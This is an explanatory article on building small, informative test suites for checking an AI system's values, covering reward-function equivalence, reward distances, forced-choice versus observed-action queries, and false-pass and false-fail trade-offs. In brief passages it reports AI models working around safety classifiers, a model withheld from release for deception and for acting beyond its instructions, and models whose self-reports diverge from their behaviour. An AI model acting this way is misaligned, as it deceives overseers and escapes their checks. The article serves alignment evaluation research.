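# Designing small, informative test suites for reward and value alignment

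## What a small alignment test has to decide

An alignment test suite is a set of questions or situations that a tester gives an AI system to find out which values its behaviour serves, together with a rule for turning the responses into a verdict. Benchmarks for language models often contain thousands of questions. Researchers who work on small alignment suites want to find the smallest set of questions that can distinguish one plausible account of a system's values from another. They borrow most of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning and some of their statistics from psychological testing.

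### Agents, rewards and queries

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, an agent is anything that observes a situation (its state) and picks an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and theorists assume the agent acts to maximize its total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines values in these terms and calls a robot exactly aligned with a human if no policy does better than the robot's under the human's reward function.

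Reinforcement-learning researchers use "value function" to mean the expected future reward from a given state. In alignment testing, it is more useful to use the term for a hypothesis about what an agent is trying to achieve, in the form of a reward function or a ranking of priorities (safety before speed, speed before cost). A tester draws up several of these hypotheses, called the candidate set, and uses the agent's answers to queries to choose among them. A query is a question or situation together with the kind of answer it allows. It might be the question "Which of these two routes is better?", which the agent answers with a comparison, or a simulated office with a deadline and an unlocked payroll file, where the answer is whatever the agent does next.

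Language models fit this scheme loosely. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review attempts to give language models psychological tests. They use "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying mental state. A candidate value function can likewise be read as only a prediction of what the system will do. Psychometricians, who specialize in psychological measurement, call a query an item. They expect a test to be reliable (its results are stable across time, contexts and raters) and valid (it measures the attribute it is meant to measure). Both are harder to achieve with a language model than with a person, because small changes in wording or context can change a model's answers.

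For example, an assistant that books hotel rooms might choose the room that suits the guest best, or the room that pays its operator the highest commission. Suppose a tester has a hundred sample requests, and in ninety-five of them the same room does both. Either kind of assistant would give identical answers to those ninety-five, so the tester can't tell which kind she has even from a perfect score on them. In the other five requests, the best room for the guest pays a poor commission, so any one of them is enough to distinguish the two kinds if the assistant answers consistently. Ten requests drawn at random would include none of those five about 58% of the time.

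### Passing, identifying and ranking

A tester may want to decide whether a system meets a stated standard, identify which of several value functions it has, or rank it against other systems on a scale. Questions that work best for one of these purposes often work poorly for another.

To pass or fail a system, a test needs a standard and a tolerance, and Brown and colleagues give a definition of alignment that includes both. Let V\*(s) be the expected reward from state s onward under the best possible policy, and let V(s) be the expected reward under the agent's own policy, both scored by the human's reward function. The agent is aligned to within ε if V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε in every state. ε is therefore the largest loss allowed in any state, and setting it to zero requires exact alignment.

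A good pass-or-fail test uses questions that would expose any agent that breaches the standard, without having to identify what that agent wants instead. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a grid representing an island, and the human's reward function gives 50 points for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two comparisons between routes are enough to verify any robot that recognises the same features and consistently maximises some reward function over them. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering about on land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water. A robot that assigned −500 to each square of water would also pass, as it should, because it would take the same paths.

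A pass therefore reveals rather little about the robot's own reward function, because infinitely many reward functions produce the same best behaviour. A developer who has to repair a faulty system may need to know which candidate it has, and finding out takes questions that split the candidate set. Say the hotel assistant could have any of eight value functions, all equally likely, and only one is acceptable. If the tester finds a request to which the acceptable candidate gives one answer and the other seven all give another, that request alone decides pass or fail. But it is a weak first step toward identifying the value function, because seven times in eight it leaves seven candidates. A request that divides the eight into two groups of four leaves four whatever the answer, and three successive halvings leave a single candidate.

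Amin and Singh showed that a learner can recover an agent's reward function to within ε using a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of 1/ε. Brown and colleagues later proved that two queries are enough to verify alignment to within ε, however many states there are. But both results assume very large queries, in which the tester designs artificial environments at will and sees the agent's entire best policy in each. A tester can't ask a language model a question of that kind, so the proof supports the claim that verification is easier than identification but doesn't estimate how many ordinary questions either would take.

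Questions of medium difficulty are best for ranking systems. Item response theory is a statistical model that predicts an answer from the test-taker's position on a scale and the properties of the question. In this model, a question that a system has probability p of passing carries information p(1 − p) about the system's position, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applied this idea to eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and still ranked the agents much as the full benchmarks did. Absolute scores were harder to recover from small subsets, especially when the new agents ran inside unfamiliar software. These benchmarks measure skill, and the same filter would harm a pass-or-fail test of values. It would remove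 a question that 99 in 100 systems answer well, such as whether to delete an audit log to hide a mistake, even though the tester most wants to catch the one system that answers badly.

Developers' own reports mix ranking models with judging whether they are good enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and ahead of two other models, but this ranking doesn't establish whether any of the four is good enough. In the same month, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Astra was not, and dropped its planned October release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Some of the evidence was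 comparative. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors, but OpenAI still had to decide how much deception was too much, which a ranking cannot determine.

### Testing, reward learning and machine teaching

Identifying a system's values resembles reward learning, in which researchers infer a person's reward function from demonstrations or choices between options so that they can train an agent on it. Reward learning questions the human before the agent is finished, whereas testing questions an agent that already has its policy. A reward learner also tailors the questions to the individual under study, but Brown and colleagues want a single test that any agent can take, which they liken to a driver's test. One project can use both methods. If the human cannot write her values down, the tester can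 first infer them by reward learning and then build the test from the inferred values.

Machine teaching and alignment testing both look for a very small set of examples. A machine teacher knows how a learner learns and picks the fewest examples that will lead it to a particular model. The teacher also gives the learner the answers, whereas a tester withholds them and compares them with the agent's. Both differ from policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward an agent would collect by the human's standards. This usually takes more data than deciding whether the agent is aligned.

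### Why testers want few questions

Expert attention is one of the resources an alignment test uses. For the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts aimed at particular behaviours, had other models help review them, and had experts read hundreds by hand, which took many person-days.

Running the agent is another cost. A multiple-choice question takes one call to a model, while an agent may work through dozens of steps on a single task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, one pass over the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models, and a pass over a related benchmark with images cost up to $2,270. A team that reran the cheapest of these SWE-bench Verified passes thirty times while adjusting its agent would spend $21,450. For *Holistic Agent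 Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating each of those runs eight times, to see how consistent the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000. These benchmarks test skill, but testing how an agent treats its instructions over a long task requires the same kind of runs. Unfortunately, the expensive tests are also the hardest to shrink. According to the same article, question-and-answer benchmarks still preserve their model rankings when their cost is cut by a factor of 100 to 200, but agent benchmarks do so only when the cut is by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

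Time is also limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before its release instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a shared connection with a cap on use. Testing then starts again with the next model.

Brown and colleagues define a minimal test suite as the smallest set of queries that keeps the probabilities of a false pass and a false fail within limits set by the tester, for every policy the test has to handle. A false pass is a misaligned system that passes the test, and a false fail is an aligned system that fails it. The minimal suite may change with the limits, the tolerance ε, the allowed queries or the range of policies. For a maximally informative suite, the tester instead fixes the number of queries, say at ten, and chooses the ten whose answers together should reduce uncertainty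 about the candidates the most. The answers have to be considered together because queries can overlap. Each of the five revealing hotel requests is highly informative alone, but after a consistent assistant has answered one of them, the other four add nothing.

Loosening a suite's pass rule makes it less likely to fail an aligned system but more likely to pass a misaligned one. Suppose an aligned system gets 1% of questions wrong through misreading, a misaligned one gives the bad answer to 30% of well-chosen questions, and these errors are independent. On a twenty-question suite that allows no mistakes, the aligned system fails about 18% of the time and the misaligned one passes less than 0.1% of the time. If the suite allows one mistake, false fails drop below 2%, while false passes rise to about 0.8%. The better rule depends on how harmful each error would be, since a false fail may delay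 a sound product and a false pass may put a deceptive one into use.

A tester can also decline to give a verdict. Huang (2026) points out in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* that a partial test can then have a low error rate just because it leaves the hard cases unresolved. Huang therefore limits the share of unresolved cases as well as the errors.

### Informative questions and broad coverage

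The five revealing hotel requests separate the two candidates, but they don't expose an assistant that books faithfully and then stalls guests who ask for a refund, because that assistant wasn't one of the candidates. Coverage is how well the chosen queries represent all the situations the verdict is meant to apply to, and a suite built purely for informativeness can have very little of it. Huang describes the same failure in comparisons of coding agents. If a partial test draws all its tasks from one software repository, agent A may beat agent B on that test even though B does enough better on the other repositories to win overall. Huang's main rule requires a test to include tasks from every group, roughly in proportion to the group's size.

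But coverage alone is a poor way to find rare misconduct. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found Claude Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of a thousand situations would contain no instance about 90% of the time. A tester who builds situations in which a safety check blocks the task might see the behaviour much sooner, but only if she has thought to look for it. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has little coverage of very long tasks or scenarios with several agents, and it considers some behaviours too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of tests.

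A designer starts by choosing the candidate hypotheses and the form of the answers, because how informative a question is depends on which hypotheses it can separate. If she can write down the acceptable reward function, she can then derive the questions from it. Otherwise, she selects or searches for questions to which the hypotheses imply different answers, and adds others for coverage. She needs the questions before she can work out how many to ask, and how many times to repeat each, to keep false passes and false fails within limits. Once the suite is in use, she also has to guard against overfitting, in which a system comes to score well on the suite's items without behaving as well in the situations they represent.

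## Choosing the candidate value functions and the form of the questions

The simplest candidate set is a short list of value functions described in words. For the hotel assistant, it might include serving the guest, earning commission for the operator, finishing in as few steps as possible and avoiding complaints. The list is easy to discuss and test, but it treats each value as either fully present or absent.

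An assistant may instead trade the guest's comfort against commission at some rate, which a tester can represent with a range of weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models from four families to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a grade of low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. Coding the grades as −1, 0 and 1, they fitted the model

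log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's grade minus B's on attribute f, and the weight β_f measures how strongly that attribute pulls the choice. Every setting of the weights is a candidate. The weights that best fitted 400 problems predicted the models' choices on 100 new ones 80.4% of the time.

If someone has already written a reward function but may have left something out, the tester can draw candidates from a posterior, a probability distribution over the rewards the writer could have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a method for computing one. In its main example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths, but doesn't consider that it might meet lava. Her training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava fits what she wrote as well as one that ignores it. Samples from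 the posterior would include both kinds, and by comparing them the tester would see that the suite needs a question about lava.

Candidates can also be built from a taxonomy of values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a list of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that earlier researchers had drawn from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Each candidate is then a ranking of the 16, and each question sets one value against another, which makes 120 possible pairs. This approach covers every published principle. But a ranking places truthfulness either always above privacy or always below it, and few people hold their values that way.

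### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

Some candidates differ only on paper. If one reward function doubles every number in another, the same actions come out best under both. Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

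Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on one square of a grid and zero elsewhere. The agent gains 9 points for stepping onto that square and loses 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 points and cancels the gain. Over a whole path, everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, so you can't tell them apart by watching an optimal agent.

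More differences disappear when the environment is fixed. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, paying 10 points for either gives the agent the same reason to act as paying 20 for one and nothing for the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this redistribution. They worked out which differences between reward functions stay hidden from an observer with unlimited data of a given kind:

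| What the tester observes | Differences that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy actions, with better ones more likely by a known formula | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of complete paths | At least scaling, rewards on unreachable steps, and shaping that treats all starting states alike |
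| Noisy comparisons of partial paths, with errors by a known formula | Only rewards on impossible steps |

Noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones. An agent that never errs shows only which option it prefers, but one that picks the better option 55% of the time in one case and 99% in another also shows how strong each preference is. This depends on knowing the exact formula for the noise, which nobody has for a language model.

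Partial paths can expose shaping, because a path that stops on the bonus square collects the 9 points and never loses the 10. But a tester who cares only about what the agent does over a whole task doesn't need to distinguish shaped from unshaped rewards. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use.

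But the intended use may be in another environment, where candidates that look identical in the test can lead to different choices. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and an agent that ranks them A, C, B. Both choose A when they can, but if A is unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least favourite. A test suite for hotel booking therefore needs requests in which the guest's best room is already taken. Redistribution is riskier still. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards which agree perfectly in one environment can disagree by any amount in a second environment wherever its transition probabilities differ. They suggest reducing the ambiguity by gathering data from several environments, which in a test suite means varying the situation as well as the wording.

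### Grouping candidates by distance

A candidate set drawn from a posterior may contain hundreds of reward functions, many of them nearly equivalent, and testing them separately would waste questions. Subtracting one function's rewards from another's is a poor way to find these near-duplicates. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its rewards greatly but leaves the behaviour it produces the same, and negating a function with tiny rewards barely changes them but produces the opposite behaviour.

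Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the shaping drops out. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions that the tester chooses. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones.

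EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, meaning which transitions are possible and how likely they are. This is convenient when the tester doesn't know where the system will run, but it means that impossible transitions affect the distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate, and proposes DARD, a distance that takes the dynamics into account.

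*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also use the dynamics but remove redistribution as well as shaping. One version adjusts each reward by the expected future reward under a fixed policy, such as acting at random, then divides out the scale and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all possible policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that an agent optimising one reward loses little under the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A large distance guarantees that some change of policy favoured by one reward would lose a lot under the other. EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the reward actually lost was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

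STARC seems the better choice if the test environment resembles the real one. It compares candidates only in the test environment, so two at zero distance may still diverge after deployment. Both EPIC and STARC discard scale, so neither measures how strongly the system holds a preference. Estimates are also rough in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise gave a reward and its shaped copy a STARC distance of about 0.9, when the true value was zero. The reward's exact opposite came out at 1.7, so the ranking was right, but a tester who merged only candidates closer than, say, 0.1 would have treated the duplicates as different.

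These distances require numerical reward functions. If the value functions are written in words, a tester can do something similar by writing down the answer each candidate predicts to every question she might ask, then merging candidates whose answers all match.

### The fewest questions a candidate set allows

The number of groups left after merging determines the minimum size of the suite. With k questions and m possible answers to each, there are at most mᵏ patterns of answers, and every candidate needs its own pattern. With two possible answers per question, eight candidates therefore need at least three questions, since 2³ = 8, even if the system never makes a mistake. Halving the remaining candidates with each question achieves this minimum, but if each question singles out one candidate, the tester may need seven. She would need about 4.4 on average if all eight were equally likely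 and she stopped as soon as one remained.

The minimum number of two-answer questions grows slowly with the length of a list of candidates, but faster with the number of values to be ranked. Telling apart 100 posterior samples takes at least seven questions, or three if the samples fall into eight groups. Four attribute weights have three independent ratios, so distinguishing ten levels of each ratio gives 1,000 candidates and takes at least ten questions. The 16 values in *Mind the Gap* have about 21 trillion possible rankings. Even a perfectly consistent system would have to answer at least 45 of the 120 pairwise questions before a tester knew its full ranking, though finding only its top value takes 15.

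Allowing a third answer reduces the minimum number of questions in principle, because two questions with three possible answers each give nine answer patterns instead of four. In practice, it helps only if systems with different candidate value functions use the third answer differently. Errors in the answers increase the number of questions needed, since the tester must repeat questions or add new ones.

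### When the true values are missing from the set

An assistant's actual value function may not be on the list of candidates. Ordinary statistical inference doesn't reveal this, because it divides all the probability among the listed candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm downward so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot's candidate objectives don't include distance from the table, so it takes the pushes as evidence about something else.

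A test can also give one candidate value function nearly all the probability when every candidate fits badly. Suppose a tester has eight equally likely candidates and twenty questions with two answers each, and assumes that any system has a 10% chance of answering each question against its own value function. The system's answers match one candidate on twelve questions and each of the others on at most eight. Each extra match multiplies a candidate's odds over another by nine, so Bayes' rule gives the best candidate more than 99.8% of the probability. Yet even that candidate fits badly, because a system with that value function would match it on twelve questions or fewer only about once in 2,400 tests.

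Bobu and colleagues address this by estimating the error rate along with the objective. Their model gives an action a probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is its cost under a candidate and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that candidate. β is zero for random behaviour and very large for perfect optimisation. If the best estimate of β is low under every candidate, the set of candidates is probably incomplete. In the twenty-question test, the best candidate would need a slip rate of 40%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

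A low β can also mean that the system is erratic. A tester can tell this apart from an unlisted aim by repeating questions, because an erratic system changes its answers, while a system with an unlisted aim tends to give the same unexplained answers again. If those answers cluster in, say, bookings for families, that suggests what to add to the list. Bobu and colleagues warn that a very flexible candidate set makes an unlisted aim harder to detect, because some candidate can explain almost any single answer. Only a larger and more varied set of answers can rule out every candidate.

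A system's choices may not fit any reward function. If it prefers room A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scoring of the three rooms reproduces its choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured how often such cycles occur in 20 language models and found fewer in more capable ones. One set of three comparisons is a weak check, because a system answering at random produces a cycle only a quarter of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested for consistency before fitting any preferences. The models' choices were broadly stable but shifted when the menu included irrelevant alternatives. If adding a third, worse room changes which of two rooms an assistant books, the candidate value functions have to depend on the menu as well as the rooms, or the tester has to accept some error.

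A decoy attribute can catch the opposite mistake, inferring values from noise. Freedman and Toni replaced one drug attribute with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. Their fitted model identified the decoy as the main reason for a choice less than 2% of the time, which is good evidence that the other weights weren't artifacts of the method.

### Stated preferences, forced choices and observed actions

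A tester can present the same conflict of values to a system in several ways. She can ask what it values, describe a situation and require a choice between two actions, also allow a neutral answer such as "it depends", or give it a task and watch what it does. Asking what it values takes the least effort, since the question can name the value directly and one answer might seem to be enough.

Language models' self-reports are poor guides to their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The self-reports were highly reliable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' actual responses was only 0.09. Wordiness was the partial exception, at 0.40.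 A tester who replaces the human raters with a language model may miss some of this gap. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language-model ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings.

Vague questions don't explain the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios that test the same dispositions. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most behaved impulsively more than half the time. Models also struggle to explain particular decisions. In 61% of cases in Freedman and Toni's experiment, the attribute a model named as most important was also the most important according to the fitted weights. Guessing among four attributes would match 25% of the time, so the explanations carried some information. Some of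 the mismatches may come from errors in the weights.

The measured gap between the values a model states and the ones it favours in dilemmas depends heavily on which answers the tester allows. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two for 24 models, using 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed "equal preference" and "depends" in the stated part and dropped those answers from the ranking. For many models, it fell to zero or below when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too. Allowing neutral answers in the stated part removed comparisons on which the models had no firm preference, but allowing them in the dilemmas left too few decisive choices to rank values by.

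So a single figure for the gap between what a system says and what it does means little without the answer format. A neutral option helps show whether a system has a settled preference at all, but it can make many of the questions in a small suite uninformative. Between 48% and 100% of the stated answers were neutral, depending on the model, and a question that every candidate answers with "depends" can't distinguish between them. Forcing a choice produces an answer, though it may be arbitrary. The tester can check for this by asking again with the options reversed.

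The order of the answer options matters because some models tend to pick the first option, and others the second, regardless of content. If the guest-serving answer is option A in all five revealing hotel requests, an assistant that always picks A will pass. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions, varying the order of attributes and swapping the labels, and sampled each version three times. At that rate, twenty questions require 240 calls to the model.

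Choices also depend on beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose patients and inferred how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. A diagnosis of illness makes sense when the weight on a miss divided by the weight on a false alarm exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of illness. A model that diagnoses illness when it puts p at 0.3 must weigh a miss at least 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm, and at 0.1, at least nine times. The researchers therefore asked for the probability separately. Even then, they could infer only the ratio of the weights from the choices, as expected from the results on scaling. All the models they tested had trouble describing the weights that best explained their own decisions.

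Some researchers doubt that a described dilemma shows any real preference. Wang and colleagues argue that a model asked about a runaway trolley doesn't plausibly believe it controls one. In their experiments, a model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. They found that models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a habit that most self-descriptions would miss. This form suits harmless choices, and all their model calls cost only about $800. It is harder to apply to serious misconduct, because a tester can't hand over a real audit log to see whether the model deletes it. The tester has to simulate one, and the model may again not believe the situation is real.

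Free conversation is closer to ordinary use but harder to score. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values they would encourage when advising a user, and compared those answers with the advice the models gave. Agreement was between 0.44 and 0.48 on a scale where random labels score about 0.30, and making the model reason first lowered it for three of the four. The researchers scored any value the advice didn't mention as neutral, so a brief reply can count as departing from values it had no room to express, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

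For a small suite, forced choices in realistic situations are a reasonable default, with observed actions used to test the most important value conflicts. Self-descriptions can suggest candidate value functions, but statements such as "I value honesty" shouldn't count towards a pass.

### When the human's standard is hard to write down

The person setting the standard has similar trouble describing her own values. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that acted on people's written instructions with agents that acted on examples of their choices. The choices conveyed people's preferences better, and many people didn't realise which method worked better for them. A tester who needs an acceptable value function would do better to ask the person setting the standard to choose between cases than to rely on a written brief.

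Some teams have a language model turn a written brief into numerical preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether the resulting judgments are consistent with one another. Inconsistency is evidence that no single scale of value produced them, but even consistent judgments may reflect the wrong person's preferences.

People can also know what outcome they want and still write a reward function that fails to produce it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state and not an unsafe one. Two switches each lead to one of these states, but she is wrong about which switch leads where. Any reward function that seems right to her therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch, and she would think any that worked was wrong. They conclude that there may be no single "true"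 reward function for a tester to recover. The example relies on rewards for pressing switches, because the robot can't act or collect reward once it reaches an end state. A reward for arriving at the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

That is a good reason to write the standard in terms of outcomes, as Mechergui and Sreedharan do. Each expectation names a set of states and limits how often the robot may visit them. A forbidden state has a frequency of zero, and a goal has a frequency above zero. Their algorithm infers what the human might have expected from the reward function she wrote. If she expected the robot to act optimally, a state that no optimal policy visits might be forbidden, and a state that every optimal policy visits might be a goal. The robot looks for a plan that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment. If it can't find one, it asks her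 whether it needs to avoid a state that causes the conflict.

In simulated grids of 9 to 144 squares, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, far fewer than one per square. A version of inverse reward design that asked no questions violated between one and six expectations on average. The algorithm requires the human's false beliefs about the environment as input, and a tester will rarely know all of them. But before writing questions for the agent, she can ask the owner of the standard the same kind of question about outcomes that the written objective leaves open.

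## Deriving a pass-or-fail test from a known reward function

If the person setting the standard can write it as a reward function, a tester can calculate her questions from it. Brown and colleagues worked out how to do this for robots that plan over many steps. Written as an optimisation problem, their minimal test suite is the smallest set of queries T such that, for every policy π the test has to handle,

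- Pr(π passes T) ≤ δ₁ if V\*(s) − V_π(s) > ε in at least one state s
- Pr(π fails T) ≤ δ₂ if V\*(s) − V_π(s) ≤ ε in every state s

where V_π(s) is the reward the human expects from policy π starting in state s, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the limits on false passes and false fails. The limits apply to each policy separately, so a tester can't excuse a weak test by arguing that the policies it lets through are rare.

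Trying every possible test is impractical, since 100 available queries can form about 10³⁰ different sets. More basically, a test that leaves out any state can't handle every conceivable policy, because some policy acts badly in that state and perfectly in all the others. Brown and colleagues therefore begin with a restricted set of robots. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that its policy is the best one under some reward function, and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's: R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. On the island, the features are land, water and goal, and the weights are the points for each.

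### Turning the human's choices into inequalities

For each state s and action a, the tester calculates the feature counts Φ(s, a), the expected totals of each feature, with later ones discounted, if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a path over two squares of land to the goal has a count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for land and 0.81 for the goal. Multiplying the counts by the human's weights gives the expected reward of the action.

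If a is the human's best action in state s and b is a worse one, her weights w must satisfy w·[Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0. The tester writes the bracketed difference as one row of a matrix, Δ, and adds a row for every other pair of a best and a worse action in every state. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive.

The hotel assistant makes a small example, because it chooses a room in one step and the feature counts are just the features of each room. Suppose the guest cares about saving money and about quiet, with weights of 1 and 2. She faces three choices:

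- a bargain choice, where the better room for her scores 3 points more on savings and 1 less on quiet, a difference of (3, −1)
- a quiet choice, where the better room scores 1 less on savings and 1 more on quiet, (−1, 1)
- an easy choice, where the better room scores 1 more on both, (1, 1)

| Weights (savings, quiet) | Bargain choice | Quiet choice | Easy choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest: (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | Sets the standard |
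| Assistant: (2, 5) | 1 | 3 | 7 | Pass |
| Assistant: (1, 4) | −1 | 3 | 5 | Fail |
| Assistant: (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Fail |

The assistant with weights (1, 4) puts too much weight on quiet and turns down the bargain. The one with weights (1, 1) never prefers a worse room, but it rates the two rooms equally in the quiet choice and might book either. An assistant passes only if its weight on quiet is more than one and less than three times its weight on savings.

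The test needs a strict inequality to exclude that indifferent assistant. Without it, the test would accept any reward function under which the human's best policy is also best for the robot. Brown and colleagues call the set of these reward functions the consistent reward set. It includes (1, 1), but also (0, 0), under which every policy is equally good, so the assistant could choose a policy that isn't the guest's best. Brown and colleagues therefore use a smaller set, the aligned reward polytope (ARP), in which every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the human. A polytope is a region with flat sides, and each side here comes from a row of Δ.

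Many rows are redundant because other rows already imply them. The difference in the easy choice is the bargain difference plus twice the quiet difference, since (3, −1) + 2(−1, 1) = (1, 1). Any weights that pass the bargain and quiet choices must therefore pass the easy one, so the tester can drop it. With more features she can't spot this by eye, so she uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each row, the program looks for weights that satisfy all the other rows but violate this one. It finds (1, 4) for the bargain choice and (1, 0) for the quiet choice, so both stay, but it finds none for the easy choice. The tester has to remove rows one at a time, because two identical rows make each other redundant and removing both could lose a constraint.

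With two features, at most two rows remain, regardless of the number of states. There is no such limit with three or more features, and the number of questions then depends on how many different trade-offs the human has to make in the environment, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

The guarantee may not hold when the human has tied best actions. Suppose she gives two features one point each, and the robot can either take feature counts of (2, 2) at once or move on and choose between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Ignoring discounting, taking (2, 2) is worth 4 to her and moving on is worth 3. If the tester averages over the tied options, moving on has counts of (1.5, 1.5) and the only row in Δ is (0.5, 0.5). A robot with weights (3, 1) passes. But it would move on and take (3, 0), which is worth 9 to it instead of 8, and the human would lose a point. Adding a row for each way of breaking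 the tie prevents this false pass, because the robot fails on (2, 2) − (3, 0) = (−1, 2). Ties can also make the test wrongly fail a robot that dislikes one of the human's equally good options but would always have picked another, so a tester should check for ties before relying on Δ.

### What the tester can ask the robot

The number of queries needed depends on what the robot can report about itself. Brown and colleagues consider four kinds of answer, each of which allows exact verification under their assumptions. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

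| The robot reports | What the tester does with it | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | Multiplies them by Δ | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | Solves for the weights | At most k |
| Its expected future rewards | Recovers the rewards, then the weights | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two paths it prefers | Compares each answer with the human's | One per remaining row of Δ |

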